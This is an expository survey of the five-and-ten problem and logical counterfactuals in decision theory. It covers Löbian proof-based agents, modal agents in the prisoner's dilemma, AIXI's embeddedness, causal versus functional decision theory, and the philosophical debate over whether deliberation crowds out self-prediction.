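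LaVictoire had hoped for a more general result about "escalating" modal UDT, which uses a stronger proof system for each successive search. He conjectured that in simple problems, a predictor using a stronger system than any the agent needed would always be right, and that the agent would choose the best action given a correct prediction. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to each half. In the first, the predictor fails to predict the agent's action. In the second, the agent gets 5 when a program that always takes the other action gets 10. The post suggests trying predictors with access to some class of arithmetical truths, though no ordinary program could implement such predictors.

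### No player does best against everyone

Game theorists had found similar limits before this work. In the 1980s, Ken Binmore proposed treating players as Turing machines, an idealised model of computer programs, that exchange their code before the game. He explored the idea of players as computing machines in *Modeling Rational Players* (1988). He wanted such a player to be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Luca Anderlini and David Canning later proved that, in several senses, no machine of this kind can be optimal.

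*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* uses a short argument of the same type to show that no program does best against every opponent. For any program X, there is an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, another program can defect against this opponent and get 5, the highest payoff. X gets less because the opponent defects against it.

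The opponent in this argument punishes X for being X, which makes it unfair. Modal agents can't do that, since they respond only to what is provable about another agent's behaviour. The paper nevertheless finds three obstacles to calling any modal agent optimal:

- If two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. An example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. An agent can therefore lose by making the sensible choice elsewhere.
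- Some agents are exploitable, but not by modal agents. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. JustBot instead cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that recognises FairBot's exact code and cooperates only with it can exploit JustBot, but no modal agent can, because FairBot and JustBot behave identically.
- A modal agent has limited predictive power. For any modal agent that defects against a program that always defects, there are slower versions of FairBot with which it can't reach mutual cooperation.

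These obstacles rule out several obvious definitions of "best", but the paper doesn't claim that they rule out every definition. It suggests that agents like TrollBot and JustBot are unlikely to arise naturally, so a player might still do well against the opponents it will actually meet, but it doesn't turn this idea into a formal standard.

Even when a best reply exists, a player may not be able to find it. Nachbar and Zame discuss this for finite automata, simple machines with a fixed amount of memory, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*. Every automaton strategy has a best reply that an automaton can play, but it may be that no automaton can work out which reply that is, though a Turing machine always can. The distinction also matters for the five-and-ten problem, where a program that takes the ten is trivial to write and the difficulty is in writing one that works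 out that it should.

Learning doesn't always solve the prediction problem either. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young show that in some games, perfectly rational players who don't know each other's payoffs can't learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. The result applies to particular games with more than one player, so it doesn't rule out that an agent choosing alone between two bills could learn what each is worth.

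### Reasoners who refer to themselves

One response to such paradoxes is to forbid the circular reasoning that produces them. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) proposes a principle of acyclicity for rational agents, guided by an analogy with the logic of truth. He argues for the principle on grounds of coherence and uses decision-theoretic paradoxes to show what can go wrong without it.

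Suppose somebody choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill will get a $100 bonus for taking the five, but only if taking it is irrational. If taking the five is irrational, it pays $105, which makes it the rational choice. If taking the five is rational, it pays only $5, which is less than the ten, so it is irrational. Either answer implies its opposite, as with the liar's sentence "this sentence is false."

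Gaifman's principle restricts how an agent may reason, but it isn't a proof that no agent can reason about itself. There is some dispute about whether his restrictions are strong enough. One critic turned the ancient Crocodile Paradox into a game and argued that a player can follow Gaifman's rules and still end up with a circular choice.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds a more basic conflict in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. If □P means "the agent knows P", the three conditions behind Löb's theorem become familiar assumptions about an ideal reasoner: it knows whatever the logic proves, it knows what follows from its knowledge, and if it knows something, it knows that it knows it (positive introspection). Löb's theorem follows for any such reasoner that can also form self-referential sentences.

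The standard logics of knowledge, S4 and S5, also assume that whatever the agent knows is true. So the agent knows "if I know P, then P" for every P. By Löb's theorem, it then knows every P, including 0 = 1. This contradicts the assumption that whatever it knows is true.

The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes only that the agent never believes a contradiction, not that its beliefs are true. Even this weaker assumption conflicts with Löb's theorem. Since the agent doesn't believe 0 = 1, the conditional "If I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" holds. The logic proves this conditional, so the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes 0 = 1 after all. Ahrenbach shows that a combined logic of knowledge and belief by Kraus and Lehmann fails as well.

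Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and offers two "Löb-safe" logics. In one, an agent believes P only if it considers it possible that it knows P. The other has a slightly weaker condition. One could instead ban self-referential sentences, but he thinks this makes the logics unsuitable for agents that resemble people. Game theorists also rely on common knowledge, whose usual definition is self-referential.

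Dropping positive introspection blocks the argument about belief, but a similar contradiction remains for knowledge. Both of Ahrenbach's logics assume that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. Unrestricted self-reference allows a sentence S that is equivalent to "the agent doesn't know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, so the agent wouldn't know it. Hence the agent doesn't know S. This is equivalent to S, so the logic has proved S and the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. The argument never uses positive introspection. Richard Montague published a proof of this kind in 1963. A logic of knowledge with unrestricted self-reference therefore has to weaken one of those two assumptions, even if it drops positive introspection.

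An agent that represents itself with such a logic therefore can't combine unrestricted self-reference, knowledge of everything its logic proves, and a general guarantee that what it knows is true. But it doesn't need that guarantee to see that the ten is worth more than the five.

### Is there a general impossibility theorem?

No theorem seems to rule out every account of logical counterfactuals. The theorems above concern particular classes of agents, or standards of success that are too demanding. Most of the agents evaluate their actions by material conditionals, so those results don't apply to an account that evaluates actions differently. Such an account may still have an evil problem, but so may any decision theory, including those that don't use counterfactuals.

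*The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals* (Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson, 2011) proves that a logically omniscient reasoner gains nothing by using counterfactuals to make predictions. The reasoner gives weights to hypotheses about how history unfolds and discards any that the facts refute. To judge what would have happened in a different history, it works out what the surviving hypotheses imply about that history. It can treat a well-supported answer as observed data, but this doesn't improve its later predictions.

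The theorem is about prediction. Di Tillio and colleagues say that deciding does require conditional reasoning, as when a pedestrian compares crossing in front of a car with waiting for it to pass. They also discuss how counterfactuals might help reasoners who aren't logically omniscient.

A general impossibility theorem would have to list demands on counterfactuals and show that no account meets them all. The demands discussed earlier conflict in places, but some of them are optional. For example, Demski's proposal lets the agent's counterfactuals depart from what the agent has proved.

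| Result | Assumptions | What it rules out | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benson-Tilsen's corollary | The agent compares provable payoffs, has an oracle and faces a fair problem | Guaranteeing the best action without trying the highest payoff first, apart from a small exception when payoffs have a ceiling | Reason under logical uncertainty, or value actions by another method |
| Evil problems (drnickbone, Fallenstein, Skalse) | The problem can work out what the theory recommends | One theory that does best in every fair problem | Use stronger axioms for each problem, or deny that rival agents face the same problem |
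| Fallenstein's problem with three outcomes | Modal UDT uses PA, and the payoff depends on what PA proves about it | Taking the ten, although a program that always takes it gets 10 | Use a stronger proof system, until someone adapts the problem to it |
| LaVictoire's pair of problems | The agent is modal, and PA predicts it | Winning both problems | Use a stronger predictor, or an agent that can read the problem's text |
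| *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* | Escalating modal UDT faces a stronger predictor | Correct prediction and the best choice in every simple problem | Possibly a predictor that knows more arithmetical truths |
| Diagonal argument in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | Opponents can read a player's code | A player that does best against every opponent | Adopt a weaker standard of optimality |
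| Foster and Young | Rational players don't know each other's payoffs | Learning to predict opponents in every game | Restrict the games |
| Ahrenbach | The agent reasons with a standard logic of knowledge or belief and can form self-referential sentences | Consistency | Drop positive introspection for belief, and weaken a further assumption for knowledge |
| Di Tillio and colleagues | The reasoner is logically omniscient | Better predictions from counterfactuals | Use counterfactuals for choice, or drop logical omniscience |

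## Can the agent treat its action as an input from outside?

Most of the agents in those theorems evaluate an action by working out what follows from a sentence such as "A returns 10". In the simplest proposed fix, the agent instead finds the place in the universe program where its own decision goes in, writes the number 10 there and runs the result. Then it does the same with 5.

For the two bills, this gives two short programs:

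```
U with 10 in place of A():        U with 5 in place of A():
    if 10 = 10, return 10             if 5 = 10, return 10
    if 10 = 5,  return 5              if 5 = 5,  return 5
```

The first returns 10 and the second returns 5. An agent D that chooses this way, in a universe that calls D instead of A, looks like this:

```
D():  for each bill a:
          value(a) = the output of U with a in place of D()
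      return the bill with the highest value
```

D takes the ten, and the Löbian argument does not apply. That argument depends on a sentence that the agent's own choice can make true, such as "If D returns 10, U returns 0", which is true whenever D returns 5. But "U with 10 in place of D() returns 0" is false whatever D does. Even if D proves in advance that it will take the ten, it still values the five at 5, so it needs neither a chicken rule nor exploration.

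### Graphs, AIXI and fixed-action copies

Causal decision theorists do something similar with graphs. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, a graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To predict an action's consequences, the agent cuts the arrows into its action node, sets the node to that action, and recalculates everything downstream, as Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Pearl writes this operation as do(action = ten). With the two bills, the agent's code causes its action, and its action determines its money. The intervention cuts the link from the code to the action, so the predicted payoff doesn't depend on what the code really returns.

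An intervention can give a very different answer from a conditional expectation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If you learned that a sensible agent had taken the $1, you would suspect a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. An intervention doesn't change the probability that such a man is there, so an agent that takes the $1 just ends up poorer. The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* makes the same distinction with a professor who considers slashing his own tires. If he ever did it, it must have made sense at the time, but that is irrelevant to what would happen if he did it here and now. The post's remedy is to add an explicit pointer from the agent to itself as an extra parameter in Demski and Garrabrant's two programs.

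AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is separate from its environment by design. It considers every program that might be its environment and gives a program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It keeps the programs that fit what it has observed so far, runs them on possible sequences of actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Each program takes the action as an input, like a button press in a video game, so AIXI can evaluate a different action by running the program again with that input. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* accordingly said that the problem doesn't affect AIXI.

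The drawback is that AIXI has no accurate model of a world that contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant point out that its environments are computable while AIXI itself is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment isn't among the hypotheses the first one considers. AIXI also assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most obvious way to put AIXI inside the world is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations. People usually assume that this fails, but nobody had analysed it in detail before that paper. Such an agent has beliefs about what it will do, so the earlier worries about conditional expectations apply to it again.

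A third approach is to replace the whole agent. Benson-Tilsen writes the universe as U(A), a program that takes the agent as an input, and his shortcut of searching over other policies calculates U(π) for various policies π. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a more selective replacement, in which the agent numbers its decisions with an internal counter. At decision n, it considers, for each action, a copy of itself that takes that action immediately and behaves as before at every other decision. If it can prove that one of these copies does best, it takes that copy's action. The counter matters when the agent will face later decisions, because a program that returned 10 in all of them would do badly for reasons unrelated to the two bills.

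One commenter asked how the agent can calculate the prospects of another agent in its position when its own place in the environment isn't obvious. All these methods need an answer to that question. D works because U's source code explicitly contains "D()" in the right place.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Things get harder when the decision enters the world at more than one spot. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself in another room. Each knows that the other is identical, and they can't communicate. With Soares and Fallenstein's numbers, the agent's payoffs are:

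| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

As a program, the universe calls A twice:

```
U():  mine  = A()
      twins = A()
      return the agent's payoff for (mine, twins)
```

The agent can write its candidate action over the first call only, or over both. Let p be its probability that the twin cooperates.

| What the agent replaces | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
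| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own call | 2p | 2p + 1 | Defect |
| Both calls | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

The agent doesn't have to run the program with one call replaced, because defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does. An agent that tried to run it would never finish, because the remaining call to A would start the same calculation again.

Both calculations in the table are well defined, and neither relies on a spurious, self-fulfilling proof, yet they give opposite advice. The instruction to "put a constant in place of the agent" doesn't determine which to use. Benson-Tilsen's U(π) replaces both calls, but only because whoever wrote U as a function of the agent had already decided that both calls were the agent. The forum proposal leaves open whether a second copy, whose counter has reached the same number, also changes.

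In Pearl's graph, the twin's action isn't downstream of the agent's, so intervening on the agent's action doesn't change the twin's. An agent that follows causal decision theory therefore defects. Two such agents get 1 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating.

Many philosophers accept this. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara defends the principle behind it, that you shouldn't choose an option if you are sure another would make you better off however the world turns out, and so recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. David Lewis had argued that the twin prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are versions of the same problem.

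### Changing the act and nothing else

Yudkowsky and Soares object that replacing only one call means imagining something impossible. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 when adding 6288 and 1048, while the sum is still 7336. An agent that changes its own action but holds its twin's fixed is imagining that two runs of the same program return different results. An agent that does this when facing a perfect predictor is imagining that the predictor is wrong this once.

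*Cheating Death in Damascus* uses a case from Arif Ahmed to show how treating an action as an input from outside can lead to a bad choice. The case is a variant of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth $1,000 and travel is free. If the agent thinks Death is in Damascus with probability q and treats its action as an intervention, it values staying there at $1,000 × (1 − q) and leaving at $1,000 × q. At least one of these values is $500 or more. Somebody offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee the purchase but not the toss, so buying the coin gives the agent a half chance of survival, worth $499 after the price of the coin. The agent turns it down because $499 is less than $500, and dies for certain.

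McNamara, who is on the causal side, opens with a case that, unlike these, has no copies or infallible predictors, so a causal decision theorist can't call it odd on those grounds. A bet pays $1 if the past and the laws of nature made it inevitable that you would accept it, and costs you $1 otherwise. If you are certain that the world is deterministic, you can be certain of winning $1 by accepting, because the past and the laws must have determined that you would accept.

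Suppose the agent is sure it will decline. It concludes that the past determined this. An intervention changes its action but not the past, so accepting looks like a loss of $1, and it declines. This is close to the five-and-ten problem, since the agent puts an absurdly low value on the action it doesn't take, and the low value is why it doesn't take it. Löb's theorem plays no part here, and the low value arises because the payoff depends on the causes of the choice, which the intervention disconnects from the choice.

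McNamara thinks the fault lies in how causal decision theorists read counterfactuals, and he would let context affect what we hold fixed when we evaluate one. Suppose Fred is standing on a roof with no net below. "If he had jumped, he would have died" sounds true, but so does "if he had jumped, he would have lived, because he would only have jumped into a net." Each is right in a different context. McNamara argues that his version of causal decision theory, which uses this flexibility, gives the right answers in deterministic cases. That may well rescue the theory as an account of rational choice, but a program would also need a rule for telling which context it is in.

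### Intervening on the algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as a rival to both causal and evidential decision theory. Under this theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and works out what would happen if that function had a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends the same theory, uses the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

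On a graph, the function has its own node, with arrows to everything that computes it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the arrows point to the agent's action and the twin's action. Setting the node sets both actions, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the node leads to both the agent's action and the prediction. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box. It does this without believing that it sends any signal into the past, because it assumes only that its function returns the same output for itself and for a competent predictor.

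Functional decision theory doesn't preserve every correlation. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. A blue-eyed agent that follows the theory takes both boxes, because a different output of its decision function would not have changed its eye colour.

With two bills and no predictor, the node affects only the agent's action and, through it, the agent's money. Functional and causal decision theory therefore both give $10 for taking the ten and $5 for taking the five. Yudkowsky and Soares show that these two theories also agree with evidential decision theory whenever everything correlated with the action is an effect of it, as long as the evidential agent isn't certain what it will do.

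But this brings back the original difficulty. If the function returns "ten", then "the function returns five" is logically impossible, and the agent has to work out what would follow from it. Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called true, which would take any logical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about how things would be if that sentence were true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operator.

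They get around this by requiring somebody to supply the graph. Given a diagram of what depends on the function's output, Pearl's do operator works as before. Pearl also explains how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and they aren't sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also acknowledges that there is no full theory of logical counterfactuals, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count as varying together.

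Soares and Fallenstein describe what would have to go into such a graph. The agent would have to recognise its twin even if the twin's code had been rewritten in another programming language or deliberately obscured. It would also have to deal with imperfect copies, such as an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, the two numbers would swap and the agent should defect. The agent therefore needs to both find the copies and know how closely each one matches it. Programmers who know an artificial agent well might be opponents of this kind. Some programs may even correlate with the agent's without referring to it, and Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear how a change in one logical fact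 should affect those programs.

### Can the agent swap functions instead?

Going back to the swap might avoid the impossible supposition, because a *different* program, such as one that always returns 5, could be in the agent's place. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory that does this. The agent goes through a list of other decision functions, works out how it would do with each, and copies the action of the best one.

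In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has examined the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines only that it runs some other function f, the predictor still predicts what d does, so the contents of the boxes don't depend on f. To make them depend on f, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d behaved like f. This again supposes that d returns something it doesn't return. The fixed-action copies in the forum proposal have the same problem when the world contains a predictor.

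Schwarz wonders why the supposition has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which is true of some agents and false of others, but not impossible for any. Under that supposition, a predictor who studies what kind of agent she faces would predict that choice. This seems promising for Newcomb's problem, but what it implies about a twin is less clear. The agent could be of a different kind while its twin stays the same, unless it also supposes that they are still twins.

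Yudkowsky and Soares regard the gap as a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Because the conjecture is still open, that comparison suits an agent that hasn't yet worked out its choice. Their remark that elliptic curves should have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false is a better comparison for an agent that already has, since the theorem has been proved. Most mathematicians would probably agree with the remark, but it is hard to see how a program should calculate those properties.

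### Has the problem already been solved for the agent?

Replacing the action with a constant is enough when the action enters the world at one known place and the payoff depends only on the action's effects. The choice between the two bills is such a case. Programmers commonly build agents with a labelled output, and such an agent can get the ten dollars this way. Using a proof search instead would be unreasonable.

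Demski and Garrabrant wouldn't deny that the substitution works, but they reply that whoever stated the problem as a function of the action, with an agent-shaped hole in the universe, had already done the hard part. An agent inside the universe can't observe the function from its actions to its payoffs, because it sees only one world, in which it does one thing. It may have to locate its decision among transistors or across several machines, and if several parts of the world resemble it, it has to decide how far to count each one as itself. They mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and has less control over things that only resemble it as the correlation weakens, but they don't know how to make this idea work.

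They also consider the suggestion that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents make up. They think this still leaves a mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* when they decide, and it mostly works.

Substitution gives up one advantage of the proof-based agents. When an agent searches for proofs of what follows from "A returns 10", the results account for every copy of A in the universe, whatever language it is written in and however deeply it is buried, without anyone having to mark the copies. Soares and Fallenstein present this as a main attraction of proof search, but they also show that the method can go badly wrong when a program's output is known. Suppose a world pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the program in it always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff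 is 3. A search that starts with the best payoff and checks Med before High therefore picks Med as the best action. Substituting each action for the program gives the correct payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and so the right answer, but someone must first specify where the program appears in the world.

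## Must an agent predict its own choice in order to choose?

Proof-based agents go wrong by proving things about what they will do. Some philosophers hold that an agent has no opinion about what it will do while it is deliberating, not even a probability. If they are right, a deliberating agent can never use "I will take the five" as a premise, and the five-and-ten problem seems not to arise.

This debate is older than the five-and-ten problem. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to suppose that someone has subjective probabilities for things under their own control. Isaac Levi later gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Gilboa, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, came to it through the argument that rational and identical players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He says that, whether or not one accepts that argument, it points to a possible inconsistency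 in the standard ways of formalising knowledge and decision, and that theorists should avoid assuming that an agent knows its own choice.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes two versions of the thesis that deliberation excludes self-prediction. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent doesn't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, it doesn't give them probabilities at all. Both apply only to the choice the agent is making now. Levi lets an agent predict its own later choices, and other people can predict its current choice.

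### What the thesis would do for the two bills

Under the weak thesis, the agent never assigns probability 0 to taking either bill, so the probabilistic form of the problem no longer involves division by zero. The strong thesis leaves no probability to divide by, so the agent needs conditional probabilities that aren't calculated as ratios. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have such probabilities, and Levi thinks that the decision theories worth keeping work this way. But the agent could still start with an absurd value for the bill it doesn't take.

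The thesis helps less with the logical form of the problem. Agent A proves P, a sentence about payoffs, without starting from "I will take the five", and P together with U's code implies that A won't take the ten. So A can't satisfy even the weak thesis just by not thinking about its own choice. It would need code that keeps PA from proving P, and the chicken rule is one way to build in that ignorance.

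Not knowing its own choice in advance isn't enough for an agent either. The proof-based agent in the Troll Bridge problem lacks this knowledge, as the weak thesis requires, and still refuses to cross.

The strong thesis also spreads beyond the agent's acts. Suppose the probability of some event E depends on whether the agent does A. By the probability calculus,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)],

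so an agent with a probability for E, and with both conditional probabilities, has one for A too. Let E be "I will have $10 tonight", which is certain if the agent takes the ten and impossible otherwise. Then P(ten) = P(E), and an agent that may not estimate its choice may not estimate its money. Spohn and Levi both accept that the thesis extends this far.

Levi uses a similar calculation against Newcomb's problem. People usually describe the predictor by how often its predictions match the choices. To calculate the value of taking one box from that frequency, the agent also needs probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for its own choice. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. His objection doesn't obviously affect Slepnev's version, where the agent gets the payoff of each act directly from the world's code.

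### The betting argument

Spohn's argument starts from a standard way of measuring belief. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and $7 is both the most you would pay for it and the least you would sell it for. Your betting rate is then 7/10, so your probability of rain is 70%.

Now suppose an agent choosing between the bills can bet on its own choice. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that costs $12 and pays $18 if it takes the five. With the ticket, taking the five brings $5 + $18 − $12 = $11, which beats the ten, so the agent should buy the ticket and take the five. A ticket that costs $6 and pays $9 has the same ratio of price to prize, but taking the five would then bring only $8, so the agent should refuse it and take the ten. The agent should accept a ticket that costs $100 and pays $106, because taking the five would again bring $11, even though $100 would be a terrible price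 for a bet on something it had no intention of doing.

Only the net gain matters, and it has to exceed $5. The agent can choose its act to fit the bet, so the bets it accepts show what would make the five attractive, not how likely it thought it was to take the five. Spohn concludes that there is no betting rate for one's own act, and hence no probability.

Rabinowicz, whose reconstruction this example follows, objects that buying the ticket is different from deciding to take the five. The agent should buy only if it is sure it will follow through, which requires certainty about its own rationality. If it can also work out which option is rational, it knows what it will do, which the weak thesis rules out.

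He then repairs the argument by pointing out that even if the agent isn't certain of following through, the offer of the ticket makes the agent more likely to take the five, which changes the probability the offer was supposed to measure. But the same reasoning seems to rule out probabilities for next week's choices, which Levi allows, because a bet on next week's choice would also influence that choice. If the agent forgot the ticket as soon as it bought it, the bet wouldn't influence next week's choice, but an agent choosing now has no time to forget.

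Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument but concludes instead that betting rates don't always measure belief. Hájek gives an example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. The bet would keep him awake, but before anyone offered it he already had an opinion about whether he would fall asleep.

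Rabinowicz describes a bet that could measure such an opinion. The agent is offered an agreement to buy or sell, for $7, a ticket that pays $10 if it takes the ten. The other party will decide whether the agent buys or sells, and the agent has no idea which they will pick. Buying would give it a motive to take the ten and selling a motive to take the five, so the agreement itself doesn't favor either choice. If it judges such agreements by their worst case, as infra-Bayesian agents do, it accepts only when its probability of taking the ten is exactly 70%. Rabinowicz concedes that such complete uncertainty is rare and that the bet isn't a promising way to measure anybody's probabilities. But it does show that these probabilities can have some connection to betting.

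### Levi's version

Levi's argument concerns what a theory of choice would still have to do if agents predicted their own choices. Suppose the ticket now pays $10 if the agent takes the ten, which the agent already prefers, and the agent controls both the purchase and the act. At any price up to $10, buying the ticket and taking the ten is at least as good as taking the ten without the ticket. The fair price is therefore $10, and the betting rate is 1.

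If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain that it will take the ten. Levi holds that if an agent is certain it won't perform an act, that act isn't an option for it, so the ten is the only option left. The same would happen in every choice, so a theory of rational choice would never rule out any option. Levi avoids this result by giving up probabilities for the agent's own acts.

Rabinowicz compares the agent to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver is happy to swerve and accelerate, but he doesn't want to accelerate if he has any doubt about swerving. Similarly, an agent may be willing to buy the ticket and take the ten without being willing to pay $10 for the ticket considered by itself.

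Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that if buying the ticket and taking the ten is an option, the agent is sure that it will do both if it chooses to. To price the ticket separately, the agent would have to treat the act as outside its control, and then it wouldn't be deliberating about it.

Hájek disputes a different step. An agent may be certain that it will choose rationally and still need time to work out what the rational choice is. Until it does, it can regard taking either bill as possible. If Levi means an ideal agent that sees the answer immediately, that agent doesn't deliberate at all, and Hájek suggests that the slogan should be "rationality crowds out deliberation". This is the more damaging objection when the agent is a program, because a program takes time to calculate and is uncertain of its output until it finishes.

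The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Levi denies that he ever called probabilities for one's own options incoherent. He says an agent can have them, but that they are a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz and Hájek agree with him that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, so the dispute is mostly about whether they are useful.

### Are the probabilities any use?

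Spohn has a simpler argument, and he told Rabinowicz that it is what makes the thesis so intuitive. An agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is, so the probability plays no role in the choice.

Rabinowicz answers that the probability does no harm either. An agent that was 80% sure yesterday of what it would do today still has yesterday's evidence, and starting to deliberate doesn't refute it. The probability may also save effort, because an agent needn't think hard about an option that looks unattractive and it probably won't choose. Skipping that thought is dangerous in the five-and-ten problem, though it may be good advice for people. An agent that wrongly values the ten at nothing, and knows that it will probably take the five, would have two reasons not to check that value.

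He has a better example in Death in Damascus. As the agent leans towards leaving, it becomes more confident that Death is waiting elsewhere, so staying looks better. As it leans back towards staying, it becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus, so leaving looks better. This is hard to describe without probabilities for the agent's own act. Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation on the idea, in which an agent keeps raising the probability of options that look better than its present mixture until the probabilities settle. With the two bills, a 50-50 start is worth $7.50, so the probability of taking the ten rises. But if the agent values the ten at nothing, it settles on the five just as smoothly. Spohn replies to Rabinowicz that decision theory was never meant to describe the process of deliberating.

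Hájek also uses examples to argue against the strong thesis. While choosing wine in a restaurant that also serves shots of petrol, he can surely judge that he is less likely to order the petrol. In another case, you study somebody's options, preferences and habits, estimate what they will choose, and then discover that the person is you. It would be odd if your estimate vanished then. A program is in much the same position if it predicts the output of some source code and then identifies the code as its own.

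### Beliefs that make themselves true

David Velleman holds that an agent can have beliefs about its next act and can choose among them. On his account, an intention is a belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. Holton explains in his lecture notes, *Free Will XV*, that an agent can then affirm any of several incompatible claims about what it will do, and whichever it affirms will be right. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom. The forum post *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* raises the same possibility with the example "I will go to the beach this evening", whose truth depends on what the speaker goes on to do.

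According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, Levi and the philosopher James Joyce have accounts of the same general kind. When Tamsin wonders whether to go to bed or stay up reading, her beliefs don't compel either decision. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) argues that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own acts. Because these beliefs are so closely tied to the immediate causes of the acts, agents can create evidence strong enough to outweigh earlier correlations. If so, an agent that has taken the five a hundred times doesn't have to predict that it will take it again.

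A Löbian proof leaves the agent no choice of conclusions, even though P, like the belief Velleman describes, is true once the agent acts on it. Velleman's agent needs "if I believe I will do this, I will" to hold for at least two acts. As the example of Rob the robot showed, a consistent PA can't prove the matching conditional about provability for both bills. PA's axioms and A's code fix what PA can prove, and the code favours one of the bills, whereas on Velleman's account the agent's existing beliefs don't fix which belief it will form.

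As the section on impossibility results explained, Löb's theorem also applies to the beliefs of an ideal reasoner that can form self-referential sentences. Suppose such an agent notices its freedom and believes of each bill, "if I believe I will take it, I will." By Löb's theorem, it believes both that it will take the five and that it will take the ten. An ideal reasoner therefore can't consistently recognise that it has Velleman's freedom in this form. People can, presumably because they form their beliefs one at a time and don't draw every consequence.

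Epistemic freedom also doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt one belief over the other. The agent can affirm either "I will take the five" or "I will take the ten" without risk of being wrong. The obvious reason to prefer the second is that the ten is worth more, and the agent has to know that before it forms either belief.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting an action from deciding on it. A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view is based on your reasons for acting instead of on evidence. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that controls your thoughts and behaviour, and tell you that they plan to send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will go walking, but you haven't decided to. This distinction doesn't apply to Agent A, because in its code, deciding on the five consists only of finding a certain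 proof.

### How far apart are the two camps?

Liu and Price (2019) argue in *Heart of DARCness* that some of the dispute is verbal. The title plays on DARC, Hájek's acronym for the strong thesis that "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences" (credences are subjective probabilities). Hájek objects that, if the thesis were true, an agent's probabilities for its options would vanish when it starts deliberating and reappear when it stops, which no standard rule for revising beliefs allows.

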